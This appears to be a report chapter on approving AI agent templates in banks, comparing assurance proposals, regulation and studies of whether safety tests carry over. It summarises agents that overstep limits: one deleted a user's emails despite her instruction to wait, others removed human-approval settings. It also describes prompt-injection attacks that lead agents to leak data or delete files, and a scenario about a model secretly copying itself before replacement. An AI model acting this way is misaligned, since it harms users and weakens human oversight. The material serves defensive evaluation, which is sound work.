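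Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, describe a case that fits the argument. They ran an agent that screened new customers of a Vietnamese commercial bank against sanctions lists, without letting the bank rely on its results. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches on a United Nations list because a conversion rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Reviewers who tested the agent on English names would probably not have noticed the problem. Vietnamese law makes the bank, not the supplier, liable for a missed match.

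### Agent Reliability Profiles

Hsu and colleagues give the fullest statement of this view in a draft from September 2026. They are members of MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, and several universities. Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. The draft proposes a document called an Agent Reliability Profile for each deployment. Each profile contains one claim, that the agent works reliably within its scope. The scope covers the agent's autonomy (in five tiers), its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to work in), its permitted and prohibited actions, and its controls.

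| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over if it cannot continue |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the task | Not applicable, as the person is already in charge |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure or at set triggers | The person, after a handover |
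| T4 | Acts without approval at the time, while software blocks anything outside its limits | The system, by moving to a tested safe state |

The tier depends on how people behave as well as on the settings. If the logs show that staff approve nearly everything without reading it, an agent set up as T2 counts as T3. An organisation can check this by occasionally including a harmless but wrong proposal and seeing whether the reviewer catches it. Two departments could therefore run identical copies of a template at different tiers if only one of them reads the requests, and a review of the template could not reveal the difference.

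The operational design domain can be very narrow. In one of the draft's examples, an agent sorts alerts about possible financial crime at a retail bank. Its profile covers alerts about customers who split up payments to avoid reporting limits or who move money unusually fast. It doesn't cover alerts about terrorist financing or sanctions evasion, even if the same analysts handle them. The draft's catalogue of controls has 55 entries, ranging from transaction caps to a tested kill switch.

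The scope is only one part of the full profile, which is

P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}.

E is the evidence. Each entry is labelled with its source: a measurement, the live settings, a signed document, a named person's word, or nothing. F is a set of minimum results, which the draft calls floors. Each floor is pass or fail, and good average performance cannot make up for a failure. One floor for the financial crime agent is that it must not invent facts in a draft report. V sets how long the profile lasts and which re-approval triggers end it early. In both of the draft's worked examples, the profile lasts a month at most. I identifies the deployment, the issuer and the method, and includes the signatures.

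Profiles come at three levels of assurance:

- **Level 1:** the organisation compiles the profile from its own documents and settings, and a named owner signs it. Nobody runs the agent.
- **Level 2:** the organisation tests the agent in its own environment.
- **Level 3:** a qualified independent assessor runs those tests.

Autonomy, domain, actions and controls each receive a level, with permitted and prohibited actions sharing one. The overall level is the lowest of the four:

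L = min{L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C}.

Suppose a bank pays an assessor to verify an agent's permissions and controls, does its own testing of the domain, and has only a policy document as evidence of human approval. Permissions and controls are then at Level 3, the domain is at Level 2, and human approval is at Level 1. The profile as a whole is Level 1, because the rule doesn't let strong evidence in one area make up for weak evidence in another.

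All of this is still a proposal. Hsu and colleagues have not yet established whether two institutions would describe the same deployment in the same words, and doing so is the first milestone of their programme. If reviewers often disagree about an agent's tier, the formula will look more exact than it is. Hsu and colleagues also acknowledge in the draft that firms have an incentive to classify their own agents favourably.

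### A profile for the invoice template

The invoice template only reads records and answers questions, so its scope as approved might be:

- **T:** T0
- **O:** bank staff's questions about one country's supplier invoices
- **A⁺:** read, analyse, draft, recommend
- **A⁻:** the other eight classes of action, from changing internal records to creating further agents
- **C:** a read-only credential limited to that country's invoices, a log of every tool call, and no links to other agents

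The table shows what happens to each element in the three reuses.

| Element | (a) Second department | (b) Card disputes | (c) Replacement model |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Same | T2 if a person approves each refund, T4 if nobody does | Same |
| O | Same | Customers' disputes and card records | Same |
| A⁺ | Same | Adds messages to customers and moving funds | Same |
| A⁻ | Same | No longer includes those two | Same |
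| C | Same design, new credentials | Needs refund limits and defences against dishonest customers | Same |
| What the bank must do | Issue a new profile with a new owner, using the old tests as evidence | Start a new approval with new tests | Suspend the profile until the agent passes a retest |

In (b), every element changes, so little of the original approval is left beyond evidence that the agent reads records accurately.

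The replacement model in (c) changes none of the five elements, because S(D) does not include the model version. The model is part of the deployment D, so the evidence E now describes an agent that no longer exists. Only the list of re-approval triggers covers the change. Hsu and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles failed payments. When the supplier releases a new model, the bank suspends the profile pending a retest, and its governance committee sees this the same day. A bank could use the 30-day delay Microsoft offered to retest before the switch, but if it missed the notice, it would be running an agent without a valid profile.

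The dispute with supporters of template libraries is sharpest over (a). Hsu and colleagues accept that one set of tests can serve as evidence for many deployments, but they still want a profile for each, because the setting can change what an agent does and how it fails. To claim Level 2, the second department would have to run the tests on its own copy. Here the two camps disagree about one round of testing and perhaps a signature. Whether that round is worth doing depends on how often a very small configuration change alters a test result, which only experiments can settle.

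### Certification by simulation

Testing every deployment would be more practical if software could write the tests. Tuan and Sanyal propose to generate them from an ontology, which here means a structured description of an industry's roles, rules and concepts. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Define what the agent may do, the subjects it may deal with, the safety properties that must always hold, the regulations that apply, and its degree of autonomy. This closely resembles S(D).
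2. Generate tests from the ontology. Each regulation produces at least one case where the agent should apply the rule and one where it should reject a violation. A numerical limit, such as the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions in the United States, adds cases just above and below it. The ontology's business measures produce calculation tests, and each permitted action produces attempts to trick the agent into misusing it.
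3. Run the agent on the tests in an isolated environment, where a language model judges each response.
4. Approve the agent if it passes at least 95% of the tests and reject it if it passes fewer than 80%. Anything in between goes to a person.

An approved agent would receive a signed certificate tied to its code, model version and ontology version. A change to any of these would void the certificate, so reuse (c) could not go unnoticed. But the signature does not cover the agent's credentials, so by itself it would not reveal that someone had given the agent wider access.

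The pass mark is also a weaker safeguard than Hsu and colleagues' floors. An agent that failed one of 30 tests would score 96.7% and be approved, even if the failure was an unauthorised payment. A floor against unauthorised payments would block that agent regardless of its other results.

Tuan and Sanyal's experiment compared ways of writing tests and did not show that certified agents go on to behave better. A model wrote 60 sets of 30 tests, covering finance, insurance and healthcare in the United States and banking and insurance in Vietnam. The researchers then checked the tests against 125 legal requirements and 25 faults they had planted in agents' instructions.

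| What the model received besides the agent's role and industry | Legal requirements covered | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 48% |
| Five types of user and six categories of test | 33% | 53% |
| Text excerpts from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| The ontology in structured form | 48% | 40% |

The ontology method scored clearly higher than the user-type method on legal coverage, and this result held with two other models. Its lead over the other two methods was not statistically significant. It caught the fewest planted faults, although its catch rate rose to 51% and 56% with the other two models. A bank that wants to find faults therefore has little reason yet to prefer this method to simpler ones.

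The results also fall far short of the scheme's own standard. Tuan and Sanyal say a certificate should require tests that cover at least 95% of the applicable rules, about twice what their best method achieved. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass mark either. The software that would run the tests and block rejected agents is a proposed design, though the paper credits such a gate with catching the error at the Vietnamese bank. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform, and one author designed both the ontology and the checklist of legal requirements. The pilot shows that software can produce plausible tests in bulk, but gives no basis for letting a certificate replace human approval.

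### Who answers for a changed use

Hsu and colleagues give each profile a named owner who signs for the deployment. If a team turns the invoice template into an agent for card disputes, someone on that team would be responsible for it, and the central reviewers would be responsible only for the evidence they supplied, although the law divides responsibility less clearly.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, is the main US guidance on how banks should manage their models. The three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with it in April 2026. It covers statistical and other quantitative models but excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". A footnote leaves banks to choose suitable controls for such systems under their own risk management.

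The exclusion matters because SR 26-2 contains sensible advice on reuse. It recommends that a bank extending a model beyond its original application consider further analysis of the new use and review the existing controls. It also advises banks to consider the risks that arise when several models rely on the same data, methods or assumptions, since a fault in any of these can affect every model that relies on it. A bank could apply both ideas to agents voluntarily. Even for the models that SR 26-2 covers, the agencies do not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act against unsafe practices.

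Hsu and colleagues argue that the exclusion left a gap in supervisory expectations. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued the same day, announced plans to ask for public input on banks' use of AI, including agents. By June, examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters.

In November, the OCC (2026) filled some of the gap by giving its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the term it now uses for AI, following an executive order. The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure rather than to technical sophistication. For example, a simple agent that can start transactions may pose more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

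*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists what a bank may document before deploying an agent and again after a material change. The list includes what the agent is and is not for, who may use it, the data and systems it may access, the actions it could take, and when a person should review or suspend it. Such a record is close to a written approved scope for each deployment. A bank may also reassess each use case when it changes materially, as the invoice template does in reuse (b). These steps are optional, because the framework guides examiners and creates no requirements for banks.

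The European Union's AI Act creates requirements, but for fewer cases. It distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system, from deployers, who use it. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

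A deployer takes on the provider's duties in three situations:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

Suppose the bank bought the invoice template and then used it to judge whether people qualify for loans. The Act classes evaluating people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the bank would become the provider and would have to carry out the required assessment and keep the technical documents. The original supplier would have to cooperate, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

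This rule probably would not apply to reuse (b), because handling card disputes is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The supplier and the bank would then keep their existing legal roles, even if the change cost customers money. The Act also does not specify who is responsible within an organisation. If the bank built the template itself, it was the provider from the start, whichever department later changes the use.

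These duties also do not apply yet. The rule on deployers who become providers is in Chapter III, section 3 of the Act. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation that delays the obligations for high-risk systems took effect on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of that chapter. The obligations were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which would include the loan agent, and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

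### The cost of approving every deployment

The obvious objection is that no organisation has enough reviewers. If each of the 20,000 BNY employees building agents made one, and each agent took two hours to review, the reviews would take 40,000 hours, or a year's work for about 24 people. If approvals lasted only a month, as in Hsu and colleagues' worked examples, the bank would need about 280 full-time reviewers.

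Those figures probably overstate the problem. Many employees' agents may be experiments that never go live, and Hsu and colleagues report just over 125 live AI uses on BNY's platform. Testing each of 125 uses for a week would take 5,000 hours, which a large bank could manage. But one use may involve many deployments, and monthly retests would multiply the work by twelve.

Hsu and colleagues' main reply is that most agents need only a Level 1 profile, which software can largely produce. A program reads the documents, permissions and settings, fills in the profile and marks any conflicts for the owner to resolve. If the agents run on a shared platform, it already holds most of this information, and an assessor can separately verify the limits that the platform places on every agent. The bank can then save its testing for agents that move money or deal with customers.

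Approving a new deployment then takes almost as little work as the quick scope check in a template library. But this also brings back part of the library's weakness, because a Level 1 profile only records what the organisation believes it has deployed, without testing it.

Such a record can still be useful. If a policy specifies read-only access but the agent's credential allows changes, the program can find the contradiction without running the agent. It might also have caught the default role in Amazon's toolkit, since permission to start any other agent conflicts with a profile that prohibits delegation. The prompt injection attack on ServiceNow's agents would have been much harder to catch this way, because a Level 1 profile would have listed the failed protection as a working control.

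The bank would also use Level 1 profiles to decide which agents to test. An agent listed as T2, with a person approving every material action, looks safer than one that acts alone. If its reviewers approve everything without reading it, the agent's settings will be the same as if they had read it, and the bank may never test that agent.

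## Do safety test results carry over to a different configuration?

A bank that tests only some of its agents assumes that the results also hold for the rest. This assumption is the first point on which experiments can help decide between the three views. If results usually hold when the department, model or harness changes, one review of a template can cover many deployments, but if they often don't, the case for approving each deployment separately becomes much stronger.

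Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, write an agent as a system S = (M, H, E), where M is the model, H is the harness and E is the environment, meaning the files, databases and other things the agent can act on. Test results can fail to carry over in three ways:

- **From bare model to agent:** someone tests M by itself and then deploys it with a harness and real tools.
- **From one harness to another:** the model stays the same but H changes.
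- **From one workplace or population to another:** E changes, along with the people and other agents that the agent deals with.

### From answers to actions

Many safety tests work like questionnaires. They describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do, often with a list of answers to choose from. One test tells the model that it is babysitting and asks whether it would keep the child safe or expose the child to something lethal.

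*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that a model's questionnaire answers are weak evidence of how an agent will behave. Inferring safety from them assumes that the model's answers match what it does inside a harness, and that its behaviour in some situations matches its behaviour in the rest. The paper mainly disputes the first assumption, and lists four ways in which an agent at work differs from a model answering a question: what it reads, what it can do, how it interacts with its surroundings, and how it processes information.

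They illustrate the difference in what a model reads with the example of a model that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that its replacement arrives tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. An agent inside the company would instead receive a mix of lunch plans, a fire safety policy, gossip about a rival's product and an email that mentions the upgrade, with no question about copying itself. It would have to notice the opportunity on its own, and it could act on it without ever stating a view.

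Despite these differences, a model's answers may still be useful if they predict an agent's actions. Psychologists use questionnaires to measure extraversion, even though filling one in is nothing like going to a party, because they can check whether people with high scores behave in a more extraverted way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that whether a model's answers predict an agent's actions is still an open empirical question. Their argument is strongest as a claim that whoever relies on the answers has to supply the evidence. A bank that approves the invoice template because its model scored well on a questionnaire needs some reason to think that the score predicts what the agent will do with invoices.

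### The same questions through three harnesses

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested part of the assumption about harnesses by giving six models the same questions directly and through three harnesses. The models were the versions available in February 2026. The questions came from four sets:

- 800 questions on whether a model relies on social stereotypes (BBQ)
- 817 questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA)
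- 500 requests, some harmful and some that only sound harmful, to see whether the model refuses the right ones (XSTest and OR-Bench)
- 500 questions on sycophancy, in which a user describes their own views and the model can either echo them or not

One harness, ReAct, lets the model reason in steps and call simple tools such as a calculator. Another adds a critic, a second copy of the model that reviews the first answer. The first copy may then revise its answer once. The last, map-reduce, has the model split the question into parts, answer each separately and combine the results. After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 scored answers.

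| How the model was used | Safe answers | Change from direct use, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 75.9% | – |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 |

Gringras decided in advance that a difference of less than 2 points was too small to matter. ReAct and the critic both met that standard, but map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions and did not.

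The averages conceal large differences between models.

| Model | Safe answers when used directly | Change with map-reduce, all questions | Change with map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | +0.8 | No data |
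| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +0.9 | +18.8 |

On sycophancy, the average change across models was only 0.4 points, but that average was a poor guide to how Opus and Llama 4 changed. Opus resisted the user's opinion in 49% of cases when used directly and 32% with map-reduce, while Llama 4 rose from 11% to 30%.

Gemini has no sycophancy result because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered those questions and Gringras had to discard its answers. Even an experimenter trying to keep the model version fixed can test the wrong one by accident.

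### How the answer options got lost

Three of the four question sets are multiple choice. When map-reduce split a question into parts, it usually left out the answer options. The model then answered each part as an open question, and the options reappeared only at the final step, when the model had to match what it had written to one of them. Of the 150 questions Gringras traced through the process, 75 had visible options before the split, but no more than five did at any position afterwards.

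He then retested 200 questions about stereotypes and misconceptions with the options put back into every part. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none for Llama 4. The missing options seem to explain much of the drop for most models. The estimate is rough because the repaired version also told the model to consider the options, which could have helped by itself.

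This makes it less clear that the models became less safe. In a separate experiment, Gringras asked five models matched questions with and without answer options. Without options, the models did about 20 points better at resisting sycophancy and about 5 points better on stereotypes, but 9 points worse on a test of general knowledge. He scored the open answers with a different method, which may explain some of each gap. Either way, a harness that changes the form of a question can change a safety score even if the model's inclinations stay the same.

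Lost information is a real fault for an organisation that uses the agent, whatever the cause. Suppose someone asks the invoice agent for all unpaid invoices except those in dispute, and the harness splits the request into parts. If the exception doesn't reach the part that runs the search, the answer will be wrong. In Gringras's harness, the standing instructions reached the parts but details of the question were lost, so a reviewer who checked only the standing instructions would have missed the fault.

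A harness's name is also a poor guide to whether it has this fault. In a small test with DeepSeek and 50 questions, a map-reduce design from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, lowered the score by 4 points, compared with 28 for Gringras's own version. In LangChain's design, every part receives the original question.

### A harmless average and a changed instruction

The critic harness made models too cautious about stereotypes, although it looked harmless on average. On BBQ questions with a passage that contains the answer, accuracy fell from 85% to 68%. On questions where the correct answer is "cannot be determined", it rose from 97% to 99%. The critic seems to have pushed models towards "cannot be determined" even when the passage gave the answer.

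In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of steps the same and changed only the wording of the review instructions. With mild wording, scores on stereotypes moved by less than 4 points. With instructions to look hard for bias, they fell for all six models, by 2 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. Similar instructions about misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores for all six. These results are descriptive and lack the statistical tests he had planned, but the largest differences are hard to explain by chance.

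This result may matter more for template libraries than the harness comparison, because few departments will replace a harness but many will edit the instructions. An added sentence that sounds like a safety improvement could make the agent worse at its job.

### What each side can take from it

Supporters of template libraries can point out that two common designs barely changed the average score. One engineer could also find the cause of the third design's fault and partly repair it in a shared template.

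Critics can reply that every copy would have had the fault until then. Those who want an approval for each deployment can point to the 35.6-point gap between Opus and Llama 4 on the same questions in the same harness. A bank could not have predicted either model's result from the average or from a test of the other model. Gringras concludes that safety needs to be tested in each configuration.

His experiment supports that conclusion for changes of model and harness. It doesn't show that a second department must repeat the tests on an identical copy, because he never compared identical copies.

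The experiment also barely tests how models' actions differ from their answers. The ReAct agents called a tool in only about a quarter of their runs, and their tools couldn't change anything outside the conversation. A model that gives the same answers through a harness might still behave differently once it can send a payment. Gringras built his test software mainly with Opus, one of the models he tested. Excluding Opus from the results shrinks the map-reduce effect from 7.3 to 5.6 points, but the effect remains clear.

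### Agents that can do damage

In *AGENTS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could take actions. They hid attacks in 76 office tasks, such as writing a manual from a folder of files, to make 328 cases. The attacks were meant to make the agent do things such as leak data, delete files or copy restricted records into its report. The researchers decided what would count as unsafe in each case before running it with all 20 pairings of four harnesses and five models, for a total of 6,560 runs. The table shows the share of runs that were unsafe.

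| Model | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 51% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 49% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 60% | 58% | 62% | 66% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65% | 66% | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 83% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90% | 77% | 77% | 90% | 83% |
| All five | 69% | 66% | 66% | 71% | 68% |

The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of harness. Averages ranged from 49% to 83% across models but only from 66% to 71% across harnesses. Changing the harness made almost no difference for GPT-5.5 but a 13-point difference for DeepSeek. A bank therefore can't apply a standard correction when it changes harness, because the size of the effect depends on the model.

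Each pairing ran each case only once, so gaps of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance. DeepSeek's gap is too large to dismiss as chance. Every case contained an attack, so the overall rate of 68% does not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

The agents finished the assigned task in 97% of the unsafe runs, so a department that tests a template by checking only that the report looks right will probably miss the unsafe behavior. Tests that use a template's sample prompts, which Microsoft recommends for its Agent Library, have this weakness.

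Bisconti and colleagues also ran their tests in more than one harness. In their scenarios, an office worker makes several ordinary requests and then a dangerous one, such as deleting a human approval requirement from a settings file. A run counts as a failure only if the file ends up in an unsafe state. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20.5% of the time in the researchers' simple harness and 24.4% in Claude Code, which suggests its result carried over fairly well.

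GPT-5.3 failed only 3.8% of the time when it worked through Codex, but in that set-up it also carried out fewer legitimate requests. Some of its apparent safety may have come from doing less. A bank that compares two versions of the invoice agent should count completed tasks as well as unsafe actions. Otherwise, a fault that stops the agent from working could look like a safety improvement.

### The same attack in a different place

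Someone reusing a template can keep the same model and harness and change only where the agent gets its information. Zhou and colleagues hid attacks in six places: the user's message, an uploaded file, a web page, an add-on skill, the agent's long-term memory and an outside tool. Attacks succeeded least often through outside tools (56% of runs) and most often through memory (88%). Attacks in the user's message succeeded in 73% of runs.

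Those figures come from different tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of the hiding place. A smaller comparison comes closer, using 32 groups of cases that share the same task, type of attack and intended harm but differ in where the attack was hidden. Testing each of the 20 pairings on every group gave 640 comparisons. In 41% of them, the agent was unsafe with at least one hiding place but not with another.

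Some of those differences would probably have appeared if the researchers had run the same case twice, and they didn't measure how many. The finding is still a reason for caution when adding data sources. If the bank has tested the invoice agent against hostile text in uploaded invoices, that test gives limited assurance once the agent also reads web pages or keeps a memory of past conversations, even if its permissions haven't changed.

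### Rules for groups of agents

When several agents work together, the rules that govern the group can matter as much as the agents. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, studied this with a game in which three agents each hold some resources and decide how much to give towards a shared target. If they fall short, a rule determines which of them the game eliminates. Elimination represents shutting down or throttling an agent in a real system. Chen ran 33,924 games, testing five rules in 228 starting positions with seven models. In each game, all three agents used the same model.

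Changing only the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. The table shows three of the seven models.

| Rule if the group falls short | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody loses until the end, then everyone does | 41% | 23% | 0% |
| A random agent loses | 16% | 40% | 21% |
| The agents vote on who loses | 18% | 76% | 47% |
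| The poorest agent loses | 48% | 71% | 46% |
| The richest agent loses | 9% | 37% | 58% |

A designer who tested only Gemini 3 Pro would choose the rule that penalises the richest agent, which was the worst rule for Claude Haiku 4.5 and three of the other models. If an organisation built a template around this rule and the supplier then replaced the model, the safest setting could become the most dangerous.

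Chen also found that deleting one sentence from the rules could greatly change the agents' behavior. In single-round games, GPT-5.1 agents eliminated the poorest agent 81% of the time when the rules said that the poorest would lose, but only 22% of the time when Chen deleted that sentence and left the consequences unchanged. Deleting it gave little protection in three-round games, because the agents worked out the rule by watching who lost.

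Chen concludes that an organisation can reuse the test procedure but not its numbers, and must run the procedure again on its own deployment. The results support reusing slightly more than that. Penalising the poorest agent was never clearly the safest rule for any of the seven models, in any starting position. So although a central team can't approve a good setting for every deployment, it might be able to forbid a bad one in all of them.

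The game is far simpler than office work, since the agents can't talk to each other and elimination is the only penalty. The test of the deleted sentence also used only one model, chosen because it readily exploited the weakest agent. The experiment shows that a rule's effect can depend on the model, but not how large that effect would be among agents that process invoices.

### Agents alone and in mixed company

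Approvers usually examine one agent at a time, but the agent may later work alongside others built on different models. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) studied this in five simulated towns over 15 days. Each town had ten agents, with the same roles, tools and laws, including bans on theft, violence and arson. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

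| Town | Agents alive after 15 days | Crime |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Very high, rising throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all lost within four days | Very high until the collapse |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Low |
| All four models | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off |

A low crime rate is not enough. The agents in GPT-5-mini's town rarely broke the law, but they didn't cooperate well enough to stay alive.

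Agents in the mixed town behaved differently from agents running the same model in a town without other models. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's good behaviour depends partly on the agents around it. If that is right, approving two agents separately doesn't establish that they are safe together. AppOmni's attack on ServiceNow's connected agents suggested the same.

The evidence for this is thin. The published figures describe one run of each town, although the researchers say repeat runs followed the same broad pattern. The mixed town divided ten agents among four models, so each model's record depends on only a few agents. The agents also had tools for punching and arson, which workplace agents rarely have. The experiment still gives good reason to test connected agents together, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often a mixture will cause trouble.

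### A sepsis model in other hospitals

Hospitals have more experience with moving a tested product to a new workplace. Epic, a large supplier of patient-records software, sold hundreds of US hospitals a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It is a statistical model and not an agent, but hospitals adopted it much as teams adopt a template from a library, by switching on a product that someone else had tested.

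*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The study measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63. At the alert level the study examined, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all stays.

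Later work suggested that the model's performance depended partly on the hospital. Lyons and colleagues (2023) compared nine hospitals in a single network and found results ranging from 0.55 to 0.73. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the model did little better than chance on predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Such signs depend on local habits, so they may not mean the same thing in another hospital.

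Epic released a new version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, so the 2021 result does not measure the performance of what Epic sells now. The case still shows that hospitals can widely adopt a product based on its supplier's figures before an outsider checks them in a new setting. It also shows that a product may need local adjustment as well as local testing, and local adjustment is harder to reconcile with a template that everyone shares.

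### Evidence from working agents

There is much less field evidence on agents. A local detail caused a failure in the sanctions checks at the Vietnamese bank, for example, but there were only 29 checks.

Bisconti and colleagues mention another case, in which an AI security researcher at Meta reported that an agent running on OpenClaw had started deleting her emails despite her instruction to wait for her approval. She said the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the harness had to condense the conversation, and the instruction was lost. The model, harness and instruction were the same for both inboxes, and only the amount of data changed.

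A single anecdote can't show how common this is, but approvers could easily overlook this kind of change. The bank might approve the invoice template after testing it on a few hundred invoices and then let a larger department use it with half a million. On paper, the task, users and permissions would all be within the approved scope. In both this incident and Gringras's experiment, the harness dropped information that the model needed. Reviewers could test for that by placing an important condition early in a long task and checking whether the agent still follows it at the end.

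### Changes that matter and changes without a test

The table compares the changes a department might make to a template with the best evidence on each.

| Change | Best evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Zhou and colleagues found averages from 49% to 83% unsafe; Chen found that the safest rule can change with the model | Retest after every replacement |
| Instructions | Gringras found drops of 2 to 22 points from the wording of a review | Retest after changes of substance, including added safety instructions |
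| Harness | Differences from almost nothing to 13 points for the same model | Retest, because the effect depends on the model |
| Data sources | Moving an attack changed the outcome in 41% of comparisons, with some of that due to chance | Test each new source for hostile content |
| Connected agents | Simulations and AppOmni's demonstration | Test the agents together |
| Amount of data | One incident | Test at the size of the real job |
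| Users | Attacks through users' messages often succeed, but no experiment here swaps staff for customers | Unknown |
| Permissions | No experiment here varies them alone | Unknown |
| A second copy under the same conditions | No experiment here compares identical copies | Unknown |

The evidence that safety test results may not carry over is strongest for replacing the model, as in reuse (c), so an organisation has good reason to require re-approval for that change.

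The gap in the evidence on permissions matters less than it may seem, because an agent that can issue refunds can clearly lose money in ways that a read-only agent can't. It is still unknown whether wider permissions also change how often an agent attempts something unsafe.

The lack of a comparison between identical copies matters more, because the dispute over reuse (a) depends on that comparison. The experiments show that test results often don't carry over to a different model, and sometimes don't carry over to a different harness or different instructions. They don't show whether a second department should repeat the tests on an unchanged copy. To find out, a bank could run the same tests many times on one deployment of the invoice template to measure how much the results vary by chance, then run them on copies in ten other departments. If results vary no more between copies than between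 repeated runs, retesting every copy would add little.

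## Can an approval carry its conditions of use? Aircraft and medical devices

Aviation regulators treat identical copies of an approved design differently from changed ones. They approve an aircraft's design once, accept each aircraft that matches it, and require a separate approval to install an approved part. They also let companies reuse approved software if the software comes with the conditions of its approval. An organisation could run a template library in much the same way, but two aerospace failures and a dispute over medical devices suggest where it could go wrong.

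### Type certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the United States, approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. Each aircraft built to that design needs its own airworthiness certificate. The U.S. Code requires the FAA to issue one if the aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

A new aircraft may need little checking if its factory has a production certificate, which authorises the factory to build duplicates of an approved design. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, the applicant is then entitled to an airworthiness certificate "without further showing". The FAA may still inspect the aircraft, but nobody repeats the original design tests. The type authorization of government computer systems also relies on the copies being identical.

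The FAA is stricter about parts. It sets minimum standards for equipment such as autopilots and cockpit displays, and authorises manufacturers to make products that meet them. But the FAA's *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)* explains that this authorisation does not cover installation. The installer needs a separate approval, and must show that the part meets the requirements for the model of aircraft it will be installed in.

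Both sides of the argument about agent templates can therefore cite aviation. Supporters of template libraries can point to the light check on each new aircraft, and those who want an approval for every deployment can point to the rule on installing parts. Reuse (b), in which the invoice agent handles card disputes, clearly resembles putting a part into a different aircraft. Reuse (a) is harder to classify because the second department's agent is a copy of an approved design, like a new aircraft, but connecting it to the department's own data and credentials is more like installing a part.

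### Reusable aircraft software

Software components such as operating systems and communication protocols can serve in many aircraft. Companies once had to resubmit the evidence for a component with each new system, or trace it back through earlier approvals and argue that it still applied. The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), also known as Advisory Circular 20-148, gives them a way to carry accepted evidence from one project and company to the next. The method is voluntary, and works as follows:

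1. The FAA first accepts a component within a real project, such as the certification of a new aircraft. It writes an acceptance letter only after it has approved a product that contains the component.
2. The developer goes through the objectives in DO-178B, an industry standard for aircraft software. For each objective, it states whether it seeks full, partial or no credit, what it assumes about later users, what evidence it has, and what work remains for them.
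3. The developer also describes the component's limits and known problems. It analyses how each adjustable setting affects the component, and lists the tests that a new setting could affect.
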